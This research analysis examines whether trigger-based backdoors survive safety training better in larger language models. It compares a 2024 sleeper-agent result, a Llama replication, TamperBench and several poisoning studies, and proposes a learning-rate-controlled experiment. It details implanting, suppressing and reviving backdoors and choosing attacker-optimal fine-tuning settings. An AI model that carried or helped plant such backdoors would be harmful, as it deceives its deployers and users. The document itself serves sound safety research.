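The persistence claim rests mostly on one experiment from 2024. According to Souly and colleagues, it found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. The closest replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (published no later than May 2026), is weak evidence for the opposite. It tested a similar backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) weights, and the only backdoor that withstood every removal attempt was in an 8B model.

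The replication used different learning rates for the two model sizes, and a mismatched rate probably doesn't explain its result. But too many other settings differed for the result to show that small models retain backdoors better.

### What the 2024 comparison covered

Safety training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication, reports that the 2024 experiment tried both but compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues describe the 2024 experiment slightly differently, saying that supervised fine-tuning worked best against the backdoors, "especially with smaller models". If the replication is right, the 2024 result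 does not show whether size matters under supervised fine-tuning, which most later experiments used.

The effect of model size on backdoor persistence could easily differ between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. A capable large model whose answers already score well has little to learn from reinforcement learning, so it might change less during training and keep its backdoor. This is only a guess, but it would mean that persistence increases with model size under reinforcement learning and not under supervised fine-tuning.

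Neither account gives the learning rate for each model size. If all sizes used the same low learning rate for backdoor removal, the bias would probably have worked against the finding, making the evidence stronger than it looks. If the larger models used much lower rates than the small ones, gentler safety training could explain part of the trend.

### Five backdoored Llama models

For the replication, the researchers fully fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared. They made five backdoored models, all with an initial attack success rate of 100%.

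Besides size, the models differed in their implanting data and their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. For three of them, the harmless answers in the implanting data came from chain-of-thought distillation, in which a model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. The researchers used Adam as the optimiser for four models and an alternative called SOAP for the fifth.

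They then tried to remove each backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which targeted the trigger. Ordinary training used everyday instructions with helpful answers from a Qwen model. Pirate training used the same kind of instructions, but the Qwen model answered in the style of a pirate. Both normally trained a rank-64 LoRA. Because badly damaging a model can also remove its backdoor, a removal counted only if the model did not lose substantial ability on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

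| Backdoored model | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Two pairs of models differ in size but match in optimiser and distillation. In the distilled pair, the 8B model resisted both ordinary and pirate training better. In the other pair, ordinary training failed to remove the backdoor at either size, and only the 8B model withstood pirate training.

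The researchers also tried to remove that last backdoor with full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights. This worked better than LoRA but not well enough. When they raised the learning rate from 3e-5 to 5e-5, ordinary training still had no effect. Pirate training cut attack success to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

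Choices unrelated to size changed the outcome about as much as size did. Among the 70B models, ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled model trained with Adam, but it failed if either the optimiser was changed or distillation was dropped. Distillation made backdoors easier to remove at both sizes, whereas the 2024 experiment found that it made them harder to remove.

### How well the learning rates suited each size

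The table gives the main training settings. The removal rates are for LoRA.

| Backdoored model | Implanting rate | Implanting steps | Answer tokens | Ordinary removal rate | Pirate removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | 2e-5 | 2,940 | 136 million | 5e-4 | 3e-4 |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | 2e-5 | 3,641 | 181 million | 5e-4 | 3e-4 |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | 2e-5 | 2,948 | 136 million | 5e-4 | 3e-4 |
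| 8B, distilled, Adam | 3e-5 | 2,780 | 127 million | 1e-3 | 1e-3 |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | 3e-5 | 778 | 37 million | 1e-3 | 1e-3 |

Thinking Machines' formula offers a rough check on whether these rates suited each size. Each figure below is the rate that the researchers used, divided by the loss-optimal rate from the formula:

| Stage | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Implanting | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary removal | 3.5 | 3.0 |
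| Pirate removal | 3.5 | 1.8 |

By this measure, the researchers implanted the backdoors at close to the best rate for each size. Ordinary removal used about three times the best rate for both sizes, which fits their remark that their removal rates were higher than normal. In pirate training, the 8B models trained at nearly twice the relative rate of the 70B models. Higher rates remove backdoors better, so this should have made the 8B backdoors look less persistent, but they lasted longer.

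If the best LoRA learning rate is instead 1e-3 at every size, as Baseten's sweep suggests, the 8B models trained at two to three times the 70B models' rate, relative to the best rate, in both kinds of removal. Under either assumption, the learning rates used for removal are a poor explanation for why the 8B models resisted it more.

The amount of implanting doesn't explain the 8B model's resistance either. The most resistant 8B model trained on about a fifth as many answer tokens as its 70B counterpart. With a cosine schedule, its weights could move by at most about 0.012, compared with 0.036 for the 70B model. The researchers found that more implanting generally makes a backdoor harder to remove, so the 8B model's backdoor should have been easier to remove.

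The training data may have favoured the 8B model, however. The harmless answers came from a 70B Llama model, so the 8B model was learning to imitate another model, while the 70B model was learning from answers much like its own. An experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) suggests that this could matter. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to show particular traits, such as concern for animals, showed them more strongly when another model had written the final version of the training answers than when the Qwen model had rewritten them itself. Nobody has shown that the same holds for backdoors.

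The two sizes also come from different Llama releases, which may have had different safety training. Pirate training used a batch size of 8 for the 70B models and 4 for the 8B ones. Because each combination of settings has only one backdoored model, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance. The researchers call their results weak evidence that smaller models are more robust, and note that other replications on small models suggest the opposite.

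### Removal depends steeply on the learning rate

The replication also tested two learning rates for removing backdoors from the same models. At a LoRA learning rate of 3e-4, pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 1e-4, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models it might never have worked.

If only the total distance that the weights could travel mattered, cutting the rate to a third would triple the number of steps. To see how far the result departs from this, suppose that the number of steps follows a power of the learning rate:

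$$\text{steps} \propto \eta^{-r}, \qquad r > \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1$$

An exponent of 1 would mean that only the distance matters. The exponent for implanting a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo was only about 0.54. Removal was much more sensitive to the learning rate than implanting, although the two figures come from different models, and one is based on the number of steps while the other is based on the number of examples.

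It isn't clear why large steps work so much better than many small ones. The arithmetic of LoRA doesn't explain it, because the distance its matrices can move still depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports the same pattern in various settings, so it probably isn't specific to one run.

A steep exponent means that a poorly chosen removal rate could seriously distort a size comparison. Suppose that two models hold their backdoors equally firmly, and that removal speed depends on the ratio of the learning rate to each model's loss-optimal rate. With an exponent of 2.1 and Thinking Machines' formula, a shared removal rate would give these results:

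| Family and hidden sizes | Ratio of best rates | How many times faster the larger model would lose its backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2,048 and 8,192 | 2.95 | 9.7 |
| Llama, 4,096 and 8,192 | 1.72 | 3.1 |
| Qwen, 1,536 and 8,192 | 1.14 | 1.3 |

For Llama, these biases are far larger than the estimated bias in poison count, which was 1.8-fold for the widest gap. They also bias the results against the persistence claim, so a 70B Llama model whose backdoor was three times as durable as an 8B model's could appear no more durable.

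These figures are rough because the exponent comes from two learning rates at one model size. The researchers report only that the slower runs took more than ten times as many steps, so the true exponent could be higher. It could also differ at lower rates. As with poison count, the bias disappears if the best rate is the same at every size.

### Backdoors that come back

Some backdoors disappeared early in removal training and then returned as the same training continued. To find out how common this was, the researchers took copies of the three 70B models from six points during implanting, starting after 100 steps, and gave each one ordinary training. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, sometimes with a spike in the training loss. Backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, so the instability of high rates can't be the whole explanation. They returned much less often in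 pirate training. The researchers don't know why backdoors return or how to predict when they will.

This makes persistence hard to measure at a single point in training. If attack success in a small model is 5% after 200 steps and 80% after 1,000, a researcher who stops at 200 steps will record a successful removal. A comparison between model sizes could then depend on when each run ended. Plotting attack success throughout training avoids this mistake.

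Another problem with pirate training is that it seems to suppress backdoors without removing them. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. This happened even when pirate training had updated all of the weights and the training back to normal speech had updated only a LoRA. Their explanation is that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to inputs that contain the trigger and replaces the hostile phrase, so the phrase returns when the habit is trained away.

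"Removed" in the pirate column of the first table therefore means that the backdoor stopped appearing, not that the model had lost it. The difference may not matter to a company that deploys the model as it is, but it clearly matters to one whose customers fine-tune the model further, since they could bring the backdoor back without knowing it existed. The size comparison is also less certain. The backdoor may have been easier to suppress in the 70B models because they learned the new style more thoroughly, in which case the result would be weak evidence of how firmly the backdoor was embedded.

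Removal training also reduced the models' general ability by what the researchers call a "fairly substantial" amount. Instruction following suffered most under pirate training, partly for the trivial reason that a model told to repeat a phrase word for word fails the test if it repeats it in pirate speech. The researchers expect further training to restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. That may be optimistic, given what happened when they restored the models' normal speech.

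Some of the damage probably came from training Llama models on removal data written by Qwen, rather than from the high learning rates. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost accuracy on a hard science test after training on answers written by Claude. Mixing in answers that the Qwen model had written itself prevented most of the loss. A removal experiment that trained each model on its own answers might therefore be able to use higher learning rates before reaching its utility limit.

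### Evidence from other models

Most other removal experiments have used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the backdoors were fragile. Souly and colleagues ran three of these experiments and also summarise *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), a study of pretraining backdoors. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) released a backdoored model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes it as an open reconstruction of the 2024 set-up, built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A personal replication from March 2026, *Sleeper Agents*, compared four sizes of Qwen2.5.

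| Experiment | Billions of weights | Training after implanting | Learning rate | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | 6.9 | 2,000 examples opposing the behaviour | 1e-5, LoRA | Almost 0% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Unpublished | Up to 1,000 such examples | Multiplier of 2 | Under 30% after 100 examples |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 8 | 100,000 harmless examples | 5e-5, constant | Almost 0% |
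| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Up to 7 | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | Not in Souly and colleagues' account | Depended on the behaviour |
| Price and colleagues' model, tested in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | 7 | Ordinary training | Not stated for this model | Removed, with little loss of ability |
| *Sleeper Agents* | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 1,000 examples, one epoch | Not stated | About 1% or less at every size |

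The Pythia and GPT-3.5 tests used the German backdoors described earlier, and the later training taught the models to answer German questions in English. The Pythia backdoor disappeared within 250 steps, while the 70B Llama backdoors took more than 320 steps to remove at ten times the learning rate. A lower learning rate should help a backdoor survive, so it can't explain why the Pythia backdoor was so fragile. That backdoor was at a disadvantage because the later training directly contradicted the backdoored behaviour, and because Pythia had received comparatively little poisoned training, whereas the 70B Llama models had about 3,000 steps.

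Souly and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo as a large model, but its backdoor mostly disappeared after 50 to 100 examples, which is hard to reconcile with the persistence claim. They suggest that OpenAI's service probably implanted the backdoor with LoRA or a similar method, which would confine the backdoor to a small number of weights.

In Pythia, a backdoor's initial strength is also a poor guide to its durability. Souly and colleagues implanted the German backdoor with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data, until each version had an attack success rate of almost 100%. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success fell slowly and at a different pace in each version. One version lost its backdoor faster than another at first, but had the higher attack success rate after 3,000 steps. If the ranking can reverse between versions of a single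 model, it could also reverse between two model sizes after the point at which they are compared.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama test is the most useful comparison for the replication because both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and the harmless examples that followed eventually reduced attack success almost to zero. In the replication, the most resistant backdoor was in this same model, and neither kind of removal training removed it. The two experiments used different backdoored behaviours and removal data, and the replication used 50,000 examples with the trigger, far more than Souly and colleagues did. Persistence can therefore range from almost none to almost complete in models of the same size.

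#### Pretraining backdoors after safety training

A backdoor introduced during pretraining has to survive supervised fine-tuning and any later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of several sizes, then trained them with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. According to Souly and colleagues, backdoors that made the models produce gibberish persisted, but those that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not. This is probably because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly counteracts the second kind of backdoor but not the first.

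All the models in that study were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text per weight than developers would normally give them. Backdoors may therefore persist differently in large models trained in practice.

The size trend that Hu and colleagues found for their agentic backdoor isn't clear evidence about persistence either. They measured attack success mainly after the later training, so the smallest model's backdoor may already have been weaker before that training began.

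#### Why small models look fragile

Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites Price and colleagues' finding that training not aimed at a backdoor can make smaller models forget it. This fits the claim that backdoors persist better in larger models, but the small models have usually also had less backdoor training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes earlier failures to build durable backdoors in models of up to about 13 billion parameters, and notes that those models also trained on fewer examples than those in the 2024 experiment. The researchers got their most durable backdoor by training an 8B model on 100,000 examples.

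The personal replication has the same weakness. It implanted each backdoor with 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger. Its removal data also seems to have kept the trigger and replaced the hostile answers with helpful ones, which is much easier than removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The replication suggests that resistance might emerge only in larger models, but the backdoor almost vanished at all four sizes tested, so the results can't show a trend in either direction.

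The way a behaviour is trained into a model can strongly affect how long it lasts, even in large models of the same size. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to behave less selfishly. One had learned this from example answers alone, while the other had first trained on documents about the principles behind it. Both then trained on unrelated, harmless examples. At the worst point, the first had lost 88% of the trained improvement and the second 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the behaviour was desirable and had no trigger. But the two versions were the same size and had the same later training, so neither size nor the learning rate of that training can explain the gap.

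## Experiments that tune each model separately, and what a decisive test needs

None of the poisoning studies described so far ran a learning-rate sweep at each model size, so none cleanly separates the effect of size from the effect of the learning rate. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for measuring how easily fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, comes closest. It searched for the most damaging settings for each model separately, and larger models still tended to score as more harmful.

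That is some evidence that size matters by itself. But part of the trend comes from better-written answers, and the experiments don't show how many poisoned examples it takes at each model size. An experiment of 375 short training runs could measure that number, probably with less computing time than one existing poisoning benchmark used.

### Forty trials for each model and attack

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights against nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, and the ninth changes no weights.

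For each model and each fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials. In each trial, it chose training settings, partly based on earlier trials, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model. It then scored the copy's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answers were. It also tested general ability with 140 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The researchers dropped every trial in which ability fell by more than 10% and kept the most harmful remaining trial.

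Without the utility limit, the most harmful version of one Llama model scored 0% on the exam, down from 40%. Such a model may comply with dangerous requests, but its answers are unlikely to be much use.

The program could pick any learning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-3, so no model had to use a rate that suited another. It also varied the batch size, number of steps, schedule, prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. The design therefore largely rules out a shared learning rate as the reason for differences between model sizes. It can't show how large a difference a shared rate would have caused, because so many settings changed together.

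### What the scores show about size

An earlier version of the paper gives average scores across the malicious attacks. They cover both base models, which have only been through pretraining, and instruction-tuned ones:

| Family and weights | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.73 | 0.47 |
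| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.70 | 0.77 |

In both families and both versions, the largest model scores 0.09 to 0.15 higher than the smallest, though the rise isn't steady. Bowen and colleagues' Harmful QA slope predicts a rise of 0.13 over this Llama range and 0.16 over this Qwen range. The comparison is loose, because their measure subtracts each model's starting score and this one doesn't. Still, a trend of about the same size appears when every model has its own learning rate.

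Most of the trend in the base Qwen models comes from answer quality. A second automatic grader, which separates refusals from quality, gave the 0.6-billion-parameter base model 0.69 and the 8-billion one 0.83. The small model refused 15% of harmful requests and the large one 12%. If only the refusals had differed, the small model's score would have risen to about

$$0.69 \times \frac{0.88}{0.85} \approx 0.71$$

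so refusals account for roughly 0.02 of the 0.14 gap. Hossain and colleagues likewise conclude that small models' apparent resistance reflects lower capability and not stronger safety. Bowen and colleagues' Harmful QA scores have the same weakness.

The results for the instruction-tuned Qwen models are harder to dismiss, because refusals fell from 45% at 1.7 billion weights to 23% at 4 billion and 19% at 8 billion, which better writing can't explain. However, the 1.7-billion model may be an outlier, since the 0.6-billion model scored higher. The utility limit also seems to have held down the harmfulness of all three models, because harmfulness rose sharply in each when the researchers allowed a 20% loss of ability. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, refusals fell only from 20% at 1 billion weights to 15% at 8 billion.

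The current version of the paper adds two larger models, with 30 trials each. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Under a second attack, however, the larger Llama model scored 0.88 and the smaller one 0.89.

These runs are weak evidence about susceptibility to poisoning because all the training data was harmful, rather than a few bad examples mixed with thousands of good ones. The 8-billion-parameter models already scored between 0.81 and 0.89 out of 1, which leaves little room for larger models to score higher. A 70-billion-parameter model also writes more convincing answers, which could also raise its score. The larger models were trained on 64 examples with a smaller search, whereas the main sweeps used 1,350 examples and 40 trials. Both differences should have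 lowered the larger models' scores, so neither is a good explanation for their lead.

Three of the nine attacks come closer to poisoning. They mix 100 harmful examples with 4,900 harmless ones, the highest dose that Bowen and colleagues used. These attacks typically produced the largest increases in harmfulness, so 100 examples of this kind may already be too many to reveal a difference between model sizes. All three used the same dose, so they can't show whether larger models need fewer harmful examples.

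### Four rules for choosing the learning rate

Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful settings within a utility limit. A different selection rule could have produced a different trend with model size from the same runs.

Suppose researchers train a small and a large model at four learning rates, using each rate once to implant a backdoor and once to remove a backdoor that starts with 95% attack success in both models. Each pair in the table gives the small model's result first. All the numbers are invented, and the loss of ability is the same for implanting and removal.

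| Learning rate | Clean loss | Ability lost | Attack success after poisoning | Attack success left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 2.50 / 1.98 | 1% / 1% | 10% / 35% | 90% / 85% |
| 0.0001 | 2.35 / 1.90 | 2% / 3% | 30% / 55% | 75% / 60% |
| 0.0003 | 2.28 / 1.97 | 4% / 8% | 55% / 70% | 50% / 30% |
| 0.001 | 2.34 / 2.30 | 9% / 25% | 85% / 90% | 10% / 5% |

Four selection rules give four different conclusions:

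| Rule | Whom it represents | Small model | Large model | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared rate, 0.0001 | Someone who copies a recipe | 30% | 55% | Larger model easier to poison |
| Lowest clean validation loss | A developer unaware of the poison | 55% | 55% | None |
| Greatest harm, at most 10% of ability lost | An attacker who controls training | 85% | 70% | Smaller model easier to poison |
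| Greatest removal, at most 10% of ability lost | A safety trainer | 10% left | 30% left | Backdoor lasts longer in larger model |

The small model is easier to poison under the attacker's rule because it tolerates the highest learning rate and the large model doesn't. The same tolerance makes its backdoor easier to remove. If both models were fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.0001 to remove the backdoor, 75% of triggered inputs would still activate it in the small model and 60% in the large one, which would reverse the conclusion about persistence.

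Shared learning rates remain common. Sun and colleagues used one LoRA rate, 1e-4, for all 12 of their models, and as recently as October 2026 Hu and colleagues pretrained three sizes with identical optimisation settings. Halder and colleagues set each model's rate with an existing formula based on its number of weights, which takes less compute than a sweep. This approximates the lowest-loss rule only as well as the formula fits the models and data.

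The attacker's rule fits someone who has a model's weights and trains it themselves. It overstates the power of someone who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset, because the developer then picks the learning rate. For contaminated data, choosing the learning rate with the lowest clean loss is usually more realistic, and the attacker's rule gives an upper bound.

A safety trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and so can't use it to choose the learning rate that best removes a backdoor. The trainer can instead use the highest learning rate that keeps ability within the limit. In the invented table, both methods lead to the same choices. The Llama replication took roughly this approach when it combined unusually high learning rates for removal with checks on ability.

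The utility limit can favour one size. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. A weak model that starts at 20% can lose only about 10 percentage points before it is guessing, so a limit of 10 points would hardly restrain it. A limit of one tenth of the starting score would allow the same model to lose 2 points, a change far too small to detect with 140 questions. Researchers need to state which kind of limit they used, and preferably report results under both.

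### A test with 375 runs

The most useful quantity to measure is the number of poisoned examples that produces 50% attack success, for each model size at each learning rate. Five sizes, five rates, five poison counts and three seeds (repeat runs with different random choices) make

$$5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 3 = 375$$

fine-tuning runs.

All five sizes should come from one model family. Qwen3 is a good candidate because it has dense models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. O'Neill and colleagues, explaining why they chose it, note that newer Qwen releases don't offer this range. Suitable sizes would be 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 32 billion. Every size could be trained at the same five learning rates, from 3e-5 to 3e-3, each about three times the last. The poison counts could be 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, added to the same 5,000 clean examples.

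The backdoored behaviour should be harmless and easy, such as answering in a different language, so that a larger model's better writing gives it no advantage. Another 25 runs without poison, one for each combination of model size and learning rate, would show how often the behaviour appears by itself.

For each size and rate, the researchers would fit a curve such as

$$\text{attack success} = \frac{1}{1 + (k_{50}/k)^{h}}$$

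where $k$ is the poison count, $k_{50}$ is the count that gives 50% attack success and $h$ sets how sharply success rises around it. For example, if success is 30% with 40 poisoned examples and 70% with 80, then $k_{50}$ is about 57.

The result is a grid of 25 values of $k_{50}$, which every selection rule for poisoning can use. Comparing all sizes at one learning rate gives the fixed-recipe answer, and the grid allows five such comparisons. For the tuned answers, each size gets its own learning rate: the one with the lowest clean loss for an unsuspecting developer, or the one with the smallest $k_{50}$ within the utility limit for an attacker.

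If $k_{50}$ falls with size at a shared rate but stays level at each model's loss-optimal rate, the shared rate created the trend. If it falls by about the same factor in both cases, size has an effect of its own. If it falls more steeply at the tuned rates, the shared rate was masking part of the effect.

Suppose each $k_{50}$ is uncertain by 25%, which is a guess. A straight line fitted to the five sizes on logarithmic scales would then detect a difference between the smallest and largest models only if it were about 1.9-fold or more. Using five seeds per setting, as Souly and colleagues did in their Llama learning-rate test, would lower the threshold to about 1.65-fold but would require 625 runs.

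That precision is enough to detect a substantial effect of model size in Qwen, but not the 1.07-fold bias that the earlier estimate predicted there for a shared learning rate. Checking whether shared rates inflated earlier Llama results requires repeating the test on Llama models, where the predicted bias was up to 1.8-fold. The results would be harder to interpret because the Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion weights come from more than one release.

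Computing power is not the obstacle. Sun and colleagues report that each of their LoRA runs, with about 1,000 examples and six epochs, took about half an hour on one Nvidia H100 processor. One epoch of 5,000 examples is a similar amount of training, so 375 runs would take roughly 190 processor-hours, although runs of the 32-billion-parameter model would take longer than average. Their benchmark took about 550 runs and 275 hours.

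### When the best rate is at the edge of the grid

If a model does best at the highest or lowest learning rate tested, its optimum may lie outside the range. Researchers should keep adding rates in that direction until the result gets worse or the model fails the utility limit.

TamperBench may have this problem. Its learning-rate search stopped at 1e-3, the same rate at which O'Neill and colleagues found the lowest clean loss for LoRA. Attack success could still be rising at that rate, as it was in both invented tables. Small models tend to stay stable at higher rates than large ones, so the cut-off may have lowered their measured attack success more and made them look safer than they are.

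Starting too low is just as misleading. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes 36 pairs of poisoned models that differed only in their learning rate, although for half of them the researchers hadn't verified that the random seeds matched. All 16 successful attacks came from the higher rate. At the lower rate, 5e-6, no model reached 60% attack success, so a comparison of sizes would have made every model look equally resistant. In the proposed test, a model that never reaches 50% should go into the grid as "more than 160", since leaving it out would bias the trend.

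Thinking Machines' formula predicts that the best learning rate differs by a factor of 2.95 between the smallest and largest Llama models, which is only about one step on a grid whose rates are three times apart. Researchers should therefore estimate each model's best rate by interpolating between the tested rates rather than picking the best of the five.

### When the best result is partly luck

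Picking the best of several results also favors lucky runs. Sun and colleagues trained three models with three different data seeds, and attack success varied with a standard deviation of up to 7 percentage points. If five learning rates are equally good and each gets one run with that much noise, the best run will on average beat the rates' true performance by about 8 points. Averaging three seeds for each rate reduces this to about 5 points.

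The amount of noise probably differs between model sizes, so the inflation is unlikely to cancel out in a comparison. In the agentic backdoor experiment by Hu and colleagues, attack success varied by 59 points between seeds in the middle-sized model and by only 9 in the largest. Keeping the best run of each would have raised measured attack success far more for the middle-sized model.

The difference between 30 and 40 trials in TamperBench is a much smaller concern. If results varied only through random noise, the best of 40 would on average be 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 would be 2.04 above it. The extra ten trials matter mainly because they give the search more chances to find good settings.

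A simple remedy is to choose the learning rate using one set of results and report a different set. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) similarly uses one part of the data to choose the attacker's settings and another to measure the backdoor. With three seeds, researchers can choose the rate from two, record $k_{50}$ from the third, and repeat until each seed has been held out once, which requires no extra training.

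The utility limit needs the same care. A score of 44% on 140 questions has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points, so in a search with dozens of trials, some damaged models will pass the limit by luck. The rule is more likely to select these models because they tend to be the most harmful. Testing the final choice on fresh questions would catch most of them.

### Batch size, LoRA rank and training length

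The best values of settings other than the learning rate might also change with model size. Sweeping them all would multiply the number of runs, so the main test should hold them fixed, and they can be checked afterwards at the smallest and largest sizes. Trying one alternative value at those two sizes, with each model's loss-optimal learning rate, all five counts and three seeds, takes 30 runs.

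Batch size is probably the smallest problem, since it barely changed the best learning rate in the sweep by O'Neill and colleagues. Poisoned examples can have less effect when several fall in the same training step, but with a batch size of 16, even 160 of them would average only one in every two batches.

A fixed LoRA rank gives small models relatively more to train. For a square weight matrix of width $n$, LoRA with rank $r$ trains a fraction

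$$\frac{2r}{n}$$

of the original number of weights. At rank 64, that is 12.5% for a width of 1,024 but 2.5% for a width of 5,120. Bowen and colleagues argued that LoRA trains about the same proportion at every size, which holds only if the rank grows with the width. The difference may not matter for a few dozen poisoned examples. Clean loss stopped improving beyond a rank of about 64 in the models that O'Neill and colleagues tested, so that is a reasonable value for the main runs.

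The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can greatly affect attack success. Sun and colleagues measured average attack success of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, although general ability was similar. They suggest that LoRA confines its changes to a small part of the model, where the poison has more relative influence. They used learning rates of 1e-4 for LoRA and 1e-5 for full fine-tuning. By Thinking Machines' formula, each is about a fifth of the loss-optimal rate for its method on a Qwen model with a hidden size of 4,096, so under-training in the ordinary sense doesn't explain the gap. Only a learning-rate sweep that measures attack success would show whether full fine-tuning catches up at a higher rate, and until one is done, results from one method are weak evidence about the other.

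Training length could change the size trend because a small model may just be slower to learn. One epoch is a sensible starting point, since clean loss gets worse after about two. But in Wan and colleagues' experiment, the poison's effect kept growing over ten epochs. If the gap in $k_{50}$ between the smallest and largest models shrinks when both train for three epochs, slow learning explains part of it. Each training length needs its own run, because with a decaying schedule the learning rate is still high partway through a longer run.

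### Removing equally strong backdoors

A test of persistence should begin with backdoors of equal strength in every model. Equal attack success doesn't guarantee equal strength, because the probability a model gives the backdoored answer can keep rising after attack success has levelled off. That probability is a better measure. Researchers could train each size at its loss-optimal learning rate with twice its own $k_{50}$, then adjust the number of poisoned examples until these probabilities match.

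The backdoor's starting strength also has to be measured after the model has learned the chat format used in the test. In the models from Hu and colleagues, attack success was low straight after pretraining and rose only once fine-tuning had taught them that format. Using the first figure as the starting strength would make it look as if later training had strengthened the backdoor.

One existing experiment comes close to giving small and large models an equal start. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poison shifted the preferences of small and large models by similar amounts at the higher poisoning rates. After the same instruction training, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, which fell from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points at the highest poisoning rate, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%.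 This contradicts the persistence claim, at least for poison without a trigger in very small models. But the shared training recipe could produce the same pattern by changing the larger models more, relative to what suits them.

A removal sweep would test that directly, adding 75 runs across five sizes, five removal rates and three seeds. The removal data should be ordinary examples without the trigger, since a trainer who doesn't know about the backdoor would have nothing else. The researchers should measure attack success throughout each run, and the main result would be the number of steps it takes to fall by half. They could then compare sizes at a shared removal rate and at the highest rate within each model's utility limit.

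Because suppressed backdoors can return, every run that appears to have removed the backdoor should be followed by another round of harmless training on different data. If the backdoor returned in large models but not in small ones, that would support the persistence claim, even if it had disappeared equally fast in both.
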